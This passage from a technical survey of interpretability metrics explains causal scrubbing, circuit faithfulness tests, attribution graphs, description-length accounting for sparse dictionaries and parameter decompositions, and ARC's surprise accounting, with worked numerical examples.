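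The component is irrelevant to the average loss, but predicting what the classifier does with a particular review requires knowing about it. Comparing the scrubbed and original predictions input by input would reveal the problem.

Redwood Research describes a related failure in which a hypothesis ignores components that suppress a behaviour, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the score of the correct name. Leaving these heads out makes the remaining heads look more effective, which can compensate for other missing parts. The simpler IOI circuit lacked both these heads and the backup heads, which may be why it came so close to the full model.

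Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset. If every new account in the payment data belonged to a customer under 20, a component that detected age would pass as a detector of new accounts. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score substantially, the original hypothesis left out something important.

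*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis within one mathematical theory. In this theory, an explanation is a simpler algorithm that stands in a precise causal relation to the network. The theory makes it easier to state what a test assumes, but the tests still disagree. Causal scrubbing and two other methods, one of them based on causal abstraction, each accept some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

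### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make when testing a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths
- what to replace the activations with
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
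- whether to disrupt a normal run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

These choices greatly changed the score of the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified connections between heads at particular tokens, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections at those tokens, which matches the hypothesis more closely, and got a median score well over 100%. Ablating at every token lowered the scores, as did replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of a mean. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit's output was higher for the wrong name than for the correct one.

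The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, while the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, while Miller and colleagues computed the percentages first and got substantially higher scores.

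The average also concealed large differences between prompts. Many individual scores were far from 100%, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Extreme scores arise easily when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, so they are not very informative. The spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying, because a circuit that overshoots on some and undershoots on others does not reproduce the model's behaviour on either. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

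Some of the variation arises because different ablations test different claims. For example, one Tracr model, a tiny transformer whose weights researchers compiled from a known program, computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. To do this, an attention head needs to know the position of each token, and a particular connection supplies only that information. Replacing the connection's value with zeros removes the information and breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on two Tracr models. When Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuits to match the ablation the methods used, and made all three work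 on connections, each method recovered the correct circuits perfectly.

The same applies to IOI, where mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, including the information that a name should come next. A circuit tested this way explains how GPT-2 selects between names. Zero ablation would also test how the model comes to output a name at all. A faithfulness score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which ablation was used, just as a loss-recovered score can't be interpreted without knowing its baseline.

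Researchers can compare methods for finding circuits on a shared leaderboard, MIB, whose tasks include IOI. The choice of ablation also affects results there. Replacing paths with their values from a contrasting prompt worked better than ablating them for GPT-2 small, but made no significant difference for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The shared procedure makes scores comparable, but researchers still have to check that its ablation suits their question.

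### Statistical tests for circuits

None of these scores has a natural threshold for success. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces thresholds with statistical tests, three of which check for properties of an ideal circuit.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. Shi and colleagues accept anything between 40% and 60%.
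- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path added to it.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits and four circuits from trained transformers. One of these four, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Another, the greater-than circuit, completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

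| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A circuit passes the first two tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so almost any circuit could pass with few enough prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.001 lower than the model fails, but one that scores 10 higher on half the inputs and 10 lower on the rest passes.

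The IOI circuit fails this minimality test but passed Wang and colleagues' test, which treats backups differently. In the network with paths A and B, removing a connection in path A changes nothing while B still works, so Shi and colleagues' test would count that connection as unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and 50% of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of these connections may be irrelevant, but others may be backups that a complete explanation should include.

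Shi and colleagues also use two less demanding tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four trained circuits did more damage than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model. These results show that the circuits are not arbitrary, but they reveal little about how much is missing. Removal also gave strange results for IOI and greater-than, where replacing every activation in the model with values from a contrasting prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

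A small circuit may also reproduce only the most probable part of a model's output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's full output. In a variety of language models, a small subgraph of mostly early-layer components could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Tests based on a few likely answers can miss errors in the rest of the distribution. For instance, the logit difference in the IOI study compares only two names, and GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. A circuit could match the logit difference exactly and still assign most of the remaining probability to the wrong tokens.

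### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units because each can do several jobs. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) instead builds circuits from sparse features. It trains a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Substituting these reconstructions for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which the paper uses to trace the behaviour of an 18-layer language model on individual prompts.

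For each prompt, researchers adjust the replacement model by adding the transcoder's reconstruction errors back in as error nodes. They also freeze each attention head's pattern and the scaling factors that normalise activations at their values on that prompt. The effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the total input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions.

The open-source tool described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* builds an attribution graph by computing the direct effect of every active feature, input token and error node on every other feature and on the output. An error node can affect later features but has no inputs in the graph, so the graph doesn't show where its content came from.

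Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. Both scores use the absolute values of the effects, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1.

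Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a single feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half its input from the tokens and half from another error node.

replacement score = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 67%

The second calculation gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, which is its influence on the output. The completeness score is higher because it counts the feature's contribution to the output even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained. The replacement score counts only unbroken paths, so errors reduce it at every step. If 10% of the input at each of ten steps came from errors, the replacement score would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while the completeness score would be 90%.

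Neither score measures whether the transcoder's features work the same way as the MLPs they replace. Matching the original output isn't evidence of this either, because the error nodes guarantee the match. Researchers therefore check a graph by changing a feature's value in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended where it did. In the IOI task, the name movers copy "Mary" because earlier heads have shifted the name movers' attention away from "John". The graph would show "Mary" passing to the output but not why the model chose it over "John", and both scores could still be 100%.

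## Counting the bits needed to describe activations, residuals and parameters

Description length is the number of bits a sender would need to transmit a network's activations to someone who can't see them, using the explanation to shorten the message. Unlike faithfulness and loss recovered, it penalizes larger circuits and dictionaries.

### The four parts of the message

With an SAE as the shorthand, the sender transmits four things:

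1. the dictionary, once for the whole dataset
2. which features are active on each token
3. the strength of each active feature
4. the residual, down to an agreed distortion

The distortion is the mean squared error allowed in the receiver's reconstruction, often expressed as a share of the activations' variance. The message doesn't include the SAE's encoder, because the receiver only has to rebuild the activations, not find the features.

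Ayonrinde and colleagues derive a simple bound for the active features and their strengths. Picking one feature out of a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and recording its strength takes B bits. With L0 active features on the average token,

bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Their example is a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 features and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per strength, which is an 8-bit number without the sign bit, since strengths are never negative.

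| Description of one token's activation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation, 768 coordinates | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

The raw figure is slightly too low, because GPT-2's activations can be negative and a sign bit for each coordinate would bring it to 6,144. The last row describes an extreme dictionary with a separate entry for each sequence of 128 tokens. Its published figure of 13,993 bits is 1,999 × 7, although the bound adds the 7 bits instead of multiplying by them. In a forum reply, an author confirmed the multiplication and noted that 1,999 bits is still more than 1,405. The SAE's description therefore remains the shortest of the three.

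The bound is also loose for the SAE because it includes the order of the 65 feature names, which the receiver doesn't need. Leaving out the order saves log₂(65!) ≈ 302 bits, so the same SAE needs about 1,100 bits.

The bound omits the dictionary, which is reasonable for an SAE of ordinary size. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 directions in 768 dimensions take 154 million bits, which is 154 bits per token over a million tokens but only 0.15 over a billion. The omission would be a serious mistake for a dictionary that memorises its data. If a dictionary stored the activation of every token in a dataset of a billion tokens, naming an entry would take just 30 bits, so the bound would be far lower for this dictionary than for the SAE. But as with the lookup table for the toy network, memorising only moves the bits to another part of the message. Each token also adds an entry of 5,376 bits to the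 dictionary, so the total is longer than the raw activations.

### Adding the residual

The GPT-2 example leaves out the residual, which holds 7% of the variance. A rough estimate of its length needs one result from information theory. Transmitting a Gaussian variable of variance σ² with a mean squared error of δ takes

½ × log₂(σ²/δ) bits

when σ² is larger than δ, and no bits otherwise. Each extra bit halves the typical error and so divides the squared error by four.

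Suppose for illustration that the activations and the residual are both Gaussian with equal variance in all 768 directions. Reducing the error from 7% of the variance to 1% takes 768 × ½ × log₂ 7 ≈ 1,078 bits. The baseline for comparison is a code that transmits the activation directly, without an SAE.

| Final error | SAE | Residual | Total with SAE | Direct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% of variance | 1,405 | 0 | 1,405 | 1,473 |
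| 1% of variance | 1,405 | 1,078 | 2,483 | 2,551 |

At either level of error, the SAE saves only 68 bits, or 370 if the sender leaves out the order of the names. Ayonrinde and colleagues call their comparison with raw activations slightly unfair, because only the SAE loses information. Under these assumptions, that difference accounts for nearly all of the apparent fourfold saving.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and this can reverse the result. For example, suppose two directions have a total variance of 2 and an allowed error of 0.01 each. If both have a variance of 1, they take 3.3 bits each, or 6.6 in total. If the variances are 1.99 and 0.01, the first takes 3.8 bits and the second takes none, because leaving it out keeps the error within the allowed 0.01. Information theorists call this way of distributing the error water-filling.

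Now suppose that GPT-2's activations and the SAE's residual both vary in only 384 of the 768 directions, with equal variance in each. For an error of 1%, the direct code shrinks to 1,276 bits and the residual to 539. The SAE's own 1,405 bits don't change, so the message with the SAE takes 1,944 bits. Dropping the order of the names reduces this to about 1,640 bits, which is still longer than the direct code.

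The bit count also depends on assuming that the data are Gaussian. For a given set of variances and correlations, Gaussian data are the hardest to compress, so better codes may exist for both the activations and the residual. An SAE is an attempt to find such a code by exploiting sparsity. Finding out whether this one succeeds requires measuring the actual variances of GPT-2's activations and of the residual.

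### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues mostly avoid the problem of the residual by comparing SAEs that have the same reconstruction error. They call the SAE with the shortest description at a given error an MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle in statistics. Finding it takes five steps.

1. Set a tolerance for the reconstruction error or for the loss after splicing.
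2. Train SAEs of many sizes and sparsities that meet it.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the error is about to exceed the tolerance.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths, counting zero as one of the values, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest sum.

The test used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. All the SAEs had a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images, and rounding the strengths to about 5 bits changed the error by only 0.0001.

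| SAE | Main cost | What the features look like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, many active features | Strengths | Dots and small fragments |
| Shortest description | Strengths and names in balance | Pen strokes that several digits share |
| Wide, few active features | Names | Nearly whole digits, like the training images |

Choosing by L0 alone would have favoured the near-copies of training images. The strokes are a better explanation because they recur in different digits. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by looking at a random sample, and people already know that digits consist of strokes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which features correctly explain a language model's activations.

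### When splitting a feature saves bits

Larger dictionaries often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. Splitting can be useful if the narrow features mark real distinctions, but an L0 penalty encourages it even when they don't.

Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which features A and B are each either on or off. One dictionary has a feature for A and a feature for B. The other splits these into three features that are never on together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. The split dictionary always has the lower L0, because it uses one feature when A and B are both on, while the first dictionary uses two.

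The bits don't always agree. A feature that is on with probability p takes

H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits per token. Suppose A and B are each on for 10% of tokens.

| Tokens with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, split | Bits, two features | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (A and B independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
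| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

Giving the combination of A and B its own feature shortens the description when the combination occurs more often than a threshold of just under 2.5%, where A and B have a correlation of about 0.16. At lower frequencies, splitting makes the description longer.

This threshold exists only because the code transmits each feature separately. The two dictionaries hold the same information, so a code that took account of which features occur together would need the same number of bits for either one (0.680 at 8%). The preference for one dictionary therefore comes from the requirement that each feature make sense by itself, not from the data alone.

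A code can also use known relationships between features. Suppose half of all tokens concern animals, and half of those concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", giving an L0 of 0.5 and a description length of 2 × H(0.25) ≈ 1.62 bits. A hierarchical code first transmits whether the token concerns an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. This takes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 bits, with an L0 of 0.75. Minimising L0 would therefore select the ordinary SAE's description, even though the hierarchical one is shorter and more natural.

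### Blocks of directions

Some concepts may need more than one direction. The orientation of a curve, for example, runs around a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. An SAE has to cover the circle with many features that each respond to a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks that switch on together. A block's overall strength shows whether the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which version.

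Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify which are active. With 4,096 blocks of three directions each and 8 blocks active, identifying the active blocks takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 8 from 4,096, or about 81 bits. An SAE with the same 12,288 directions, 24 of them active, needs 247 bits to identify the active ones. But the block code has to transmit a value for all three directions of every active block, even when one value would be enough.

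Larger blocks always improved reconstruction in these experiments, so Fel and colleagues could not use explained variance to choose the block size. They compared description lengths instead, including the dictionary and the residual. To decide how much distortion to allow, they degraded the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and measured how well simple classifiers could still use them. Classifying images and outlining objects worked almost normally until the error reached about 20% of the variance, while estimating depth required an error of no more than about 10%.

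With the main version of the method and a distortion of 20%, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The best block size was two to four dimensions and shrank as the number of blocks grew. Other versions and distortions gave broadly similar results, but in a version with fewer constraints on the directions, the best size ranged from one to three dimensions, so single directions sometimes did as well as any block. Fel and colleagues consider the general advantage of blocks reliable, but not the exact best size, because description lengths differed little near the minimum.

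Each comparison also kept the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so a code with blocks of three had three times as many directions as the single-direction code it was compared with. The bit count accounts for the extra directions, but it would be fairer to compare against the best single-direction code of any size.

Two other results support the use of blocks. When Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used only about three. In InceptionV1, an older image model known for its curve-detecting neurons, a single block covered all the orientations that had been split across separate neurons and SAE features. The number of curve features in an SAE may thus reflect the SAE's design more than the network's.

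### Describing the parameters instead of the activations

All these codes describe what a network computes. Parameter decomposition instead tries to explain the network's weights by dividing them into simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any given token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the latest form, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

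VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent, which multiplies u by the dot product of v and the incoming activation. The leftover matrix Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A second network, the causal importance function, uses the activations to assign every subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. Training pushes these importances down so that each token needs as few subcomponents as possible.

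To check that the unimportant subcomponents really are unimportant, VPD requires that the output stay the same when any combination of them is wholly or partly removed. Removing them all at once is not enough, because their effects can cancel. If one adds 5 to some value and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the value unchanged, but removing only one changes it. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones together with ones that an optimiser has chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

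This requirement also rules out memorisation. One could otherwise reproduce every output perfectly by inventing a separate set of weights for each training text and marking each set as important only on its own text. But the other sets can stay switched on during the test, and their combined effect would ruin the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. An average token needed 205 subcomponents. The table shows the model's loss with different selections of subcomponents, all without Δ. The last column shows when in training the original model had the same loss.

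| What remains on each token | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength, no lower than its importance | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row matters most to someone who wants to read the explanation, because it keeps only the subcomponents that the explanation mentions. Adding the supposedly unimportant ones back at random strengths improves the loss, so together they still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures favourably with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for one layer of GPT-4, but caution that the models may differ in how efficiently they used their compute. The measures also differ, because Gao and colleagues used a curve fitted to fully trained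 models of different sizes, while this table uses one model's progress during training.

The worst-case results are much weaker. After 20 steps of optimisation to find a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so removing subcomponents judged unimportant can do far more harm than replacing the model with uniform guessing.

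Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every attack. Suppose 100 circuits that are inactive on a token each add an error of 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. The errors normally cancel, but an optimiser that removes only the negative ones creates an error of 0.5. To limit such attacks, the evaluation has to use the same combination of removals for a whole batch of texts. Nobody knows how much robustness is enough, but Bushnaq and colleagues say their decomposition should be more robust.

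VPD does better on feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold. The transcoders trained for comparison used nearly all the features available, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000.

### How short the parameter description is

Based on the published dimensions, a subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers and one of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. The 10,000 subcomponents in use therefore contain roughly 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The decomposition may be no shorter as a description of all the weights, but it shortens the description of a single token, which involves 205 subcomponents and at most 0.8 million numbers, or 3% of the original.

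The count leaves out the causal importance function, the rule for when each subcomponent matters. This function is an eight-layer transformer with, judging by its dimensions, over 500 million parameters, making it several times larger than the model it helps to explain. A sender could leave it out of the message by naming the important subcomponents on each token, just as a sender using an SAE can leave out the encoder. But predicting which subcomponents will matter on a new input requires either this network or a simpler rule that nobody has yet written down.

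Bushnaq and colleagues also use description length to motivate an extra training penalty on frequently used subcomponents. A subcomponent that matters on many tokens needs more precise numbers, because a rounding error in it does damage more often. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that matters on four times as many tokens needs one more bit per number. The penalty makes VPD more likely to put unrelated computations in separate subcomponents, even when they could fit into one.

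They acknowledge that short descriptions of parameters are "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation, which is their actual goal. Two subcomponents can each be simple and still interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through the same nonlinear neuron. Counting the numbers in each subcomponent doesn't capture this interaction, and no accepted measure does.

### Objections to counting bits

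One objection to counting bits is that the total depends on the code and on the formula for the residual. The same GPT-2 SAE takes 1,405 bits if the sender keeps the order of the names and 1,100 if the sender drops it, and a different code can remove the penalty for feature splitting. Fel and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian formula for the residual with a smoother one, ½ × log₂(1 + σ²/δ), to keep their results stable. If the residual's variance is half the allowed distortion in each of 768 directions, the usual formula gives 0 bits and the smoother one gives 225.

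Including a description of the code in the message is part of the answer. It stops anyone from hiding information in a code tailored to the data, and it adds few bits per token when the dataset is large. But any particular code still gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest possible description, so a better code could reverse a close comparison. A 68-bit difference between an SAE and a direct code is too small to support a conclusion when one change to the code makes a 302-bit difference. A result that holds across several codes and distortions, like the general advantage of blocks, deserves more confidence.

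A direction whose variance is below the allowed error adds no bits, so leaving it out of the dictionary does not lengthen the description. At a distortion of 20%, such a direction could carry a clear yes-or-no signal that later layers use. Measuring distortion by the loss after splicing would reveal the omission if the signal affected the loss on the chosen text.

The other main objection is that a short description may be impossible to understand. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this and add a requirement, independent additivity, that the explanation of several features be the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider 312 million pairs of features, as well as larger combinations. The requirement excludes decoders that combine features in arbitrary ways, even if they would compress better. They then use description length to choose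 only among explanations that people can read one feature at a time.

Even so, the bits measure only the length of lists of numbers, and researchers have to test separately whether a person can work out what each feature means. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after they ignored importances below 0.1.

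## Surprise accounting

Description length counts the bits needed to describe a network's activations or weights. Surprise accounting, a method from ARC, takes the network as given and instead uses bits to score an explanation of something the network does.

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation

Both terms are code lengths in bits. The first is for the facts about the network that the explanation relies on. The second is for the network's behaviour, using the probabilities that follow from the explanation. Anything that follows logically from facts already counted adds no bits.

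### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The worked example from ARC is a small logic circuit. Its eight on–off inputs feed two halves with the same layout. Each half combines the inputs in pairs with four gates, combines the results with two more, and combines those with one more. A final gate joins the two halves. Every gate is an AND or an OR, and any wire into a gate may carry a NOT, which reverses its value. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, even though the arrangement looks random.

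| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOTs in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the ANDs and ORs in the two halves follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is like a coin flip that happened to land on TRUE, so 256 outputs cost 256 bits.

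The second row uses only the fact that the final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so this fact adds 1 bit. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens a quarter of the time if the inputs are random. Each TRUE now has a probability of ¾, and 256 of them add 256 × log₂(4/3) = 106.25 bits.

The third row compares the two halves wire by wire. There are 15 pairs of corresponding wires, with eight at the inputs, then four, then two, and one leading into the final gate. Exactly one wire carries a NOT in each of the eight input pairs, while either both or neither do in each of the other seven. Each match or mismatch had an even chance, so together they add 15 bits of surprise.

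Corresponding gates in the first layer therefore receive opposite inputs. If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are also opposite. If both are ANDs or both are ORs, their outputs agree half the time, so they are uncorrelated. Someone who doesn't know the gate types has to average over these cases, which turns a correlation of −1 into −½. The next two layers halve it again, to −¼ and then −⅛ at the final gate. This lowers the chance that both of the final gate's inputs are FALSE from 0.25 to ¼ × (1 − ⅛) ≈ 0.219. The probability of TRUE is then about 0.781, and the total surprise of 256 TRUE outputs is 91.17 bits. The 15 extra bits of explanation reduce the surprise of the outputs by 15.08 bits, a net gain of less than a tenth of a bit.

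The last row adds that whenever a gate in one half is an AND, its counterpart in the other half is an OR. There are seven such pairs, at 1 bit each. The two halves therefore always give opposite answers, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, which leaves no remaining surprise about the output.

The two patterns are much more useful together than apart. Without the pattern of NOTs, the pattern of ANDs and ORs adds 7 bits and leaves the final probability at ¾, which raises the total to 114.25 bits. A search that added one fact at a time and kept only those that helped immediately would discard that pattern. ARC hopes to find explanations of real networks by starting with a general explanation that has many adjustable parameters and using gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. This would adjust all the parameters at once, although it could still get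 stuck.

Nobody can check every input to a large network, so in practice the phenomenon would have to be something that sampling can establish. For the circuit, this might be "the output is TRUE for at least 99% of inputs", which allows two exceptions. There are 32,897 (about 2^15) ways to have at most two exceptions, so with no explanation the surprise of this weaker fact is still 256 − 15 = 241 bits. The 23-bit explanation is still far better than none, and it shows that there are no exceptions. Similarly, one could look for the best explanation of why a network rarely does something harmful, then use it to work out how rare the harm is.

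### Bits of optimisation

To decide when an explanation's total surprise is low enough to stop searching, ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the phenomenon. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random circuits applies 10 bits of optimisation. More generally, if a fraction p of random candidates would have passed the selection, the selection applied log₂(1/p) bits. An explanation is full if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation applied.

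The circuit has 15 gates and 30 wires into them. Each gate or wire involves one two-way choice, so a complete description takes 45 bits. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it with every value reversed to make the bottom half, and joining the halves with an OR gate. The copying fixed all 21 choices in the bottom half, which accounts for 21 bits. The final gate had to be an OR, and the two wires leading into it had to match, which adds 2 bits. The total of 23 bits of optimisation equals the total surprise, so the explanation is full. A random circuit with this layout has a 1 in 8.4 million chance of following the same pattern.

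The count also shows why a network's size limits how much optimisation training can apply. There are only 2⁴⁵ circuits with this layout, so even a selection that only one circuit could pass would apply 45 bits. Similarly, if a network's weights take up N bits of storage, training can't have applied more than N bits of optimisation. It will usually have applied far fewer, because many settings of the weights work equally well.

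A full explanation doesn't necessarily have the lowest total surprise. ARC argues that, barring accidents, its circuit has no further structure to exploit, but the circuit has more structure than it needs. For any input, at least one of the gates "a OR b" and "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)" is TRUE, even though both are ORs. Allowing for NOTs further along, only one of the four possible combinations of gates in each pair can let a FALSE through. Checking that none of the seven pairs has this combination adds 7 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.9 bits of surprise instead of 7, which brings the total to 18.9 bits. The rule is therefore a standard for being good enough, and a total that meets it may still be reducible.

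For a trained network, counting the bits is much harder. One could generate random weights and measure what fraction of the resulting networks perform as well as the trained one, but confirming 40 bits of optimisation this way would take about a trillion networks. Another approach is to look for a short description of the weights. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, one of its members gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, plus a random seed, would in principle reproduce every weight. But nobody can learn much from that description without rerunning the training. He suggests that explaining AlphaZero's structure may take a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. If so, the size of a full explanation depends on how much computation its user can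 run.

He describes many of these ideas as half-baked and says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Most cryptographers also believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. In the worst case, a network's weights would be scrambled like this, and a short explanation might exist but be impossible to find. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training puts it into the weights.

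### Three networks that find the second-largest number

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC analysed three recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks read one number at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each. ARC set out to explain each network's accuracy on random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

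| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Size of the weights at 32 bits each | Fully explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 320 bits | Yes, in about 40 bits |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 1,024 bits | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 13,824 bits | No |

The smallest network identifies which of two numbers is smaller. ARC built a perfect version by hand, in which one neuron computes the second number minus the first and the other computes the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the network picks the second position. The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. ARC explains its accuracy in five steps.

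1. Rescale the neurons so that the weights from the input are exactly +1 or −1. One can do this to any such network without changing its behaviour, so it costs nothing.
2. Check the signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size. This costs 14 bits.
3. Deduce that the network's preference for the second position has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. This is free, because it follows from step 2.
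4. In four of the regions, check which coefficient is larger. This costs 4 bits and guarantees the right answer throughout those regions.
5. In the other two regions, which contain the line where the numbers are equal, check that the coefficients agree to within 1 part in 2¹¹. This costs 11 bits per region, or 22 in all.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. Almost no surprise is left over, because the explanation also predicts the network's mistakes. A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 between the coefficients tilts the network's dividing line slightly away from the correct one. The thin wedges between the two lines contain about 1 in 13,000 inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

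ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation behind the network, since making the coefficients in step 5 nearly equal probably took some optimisation. This is a judgement, as ARC doesn't report a measurement of the optimisation. The count could also be one bit lower, because one of the 40 bits specifies the order of the two hidden neurons. That order is arbitrary, like the order of feature names in the code for an SAE, since swapping the neurons changes only their labels. For a network with 16 hidden neurons, the order would take log₂(16!) ≈ 44 bits.

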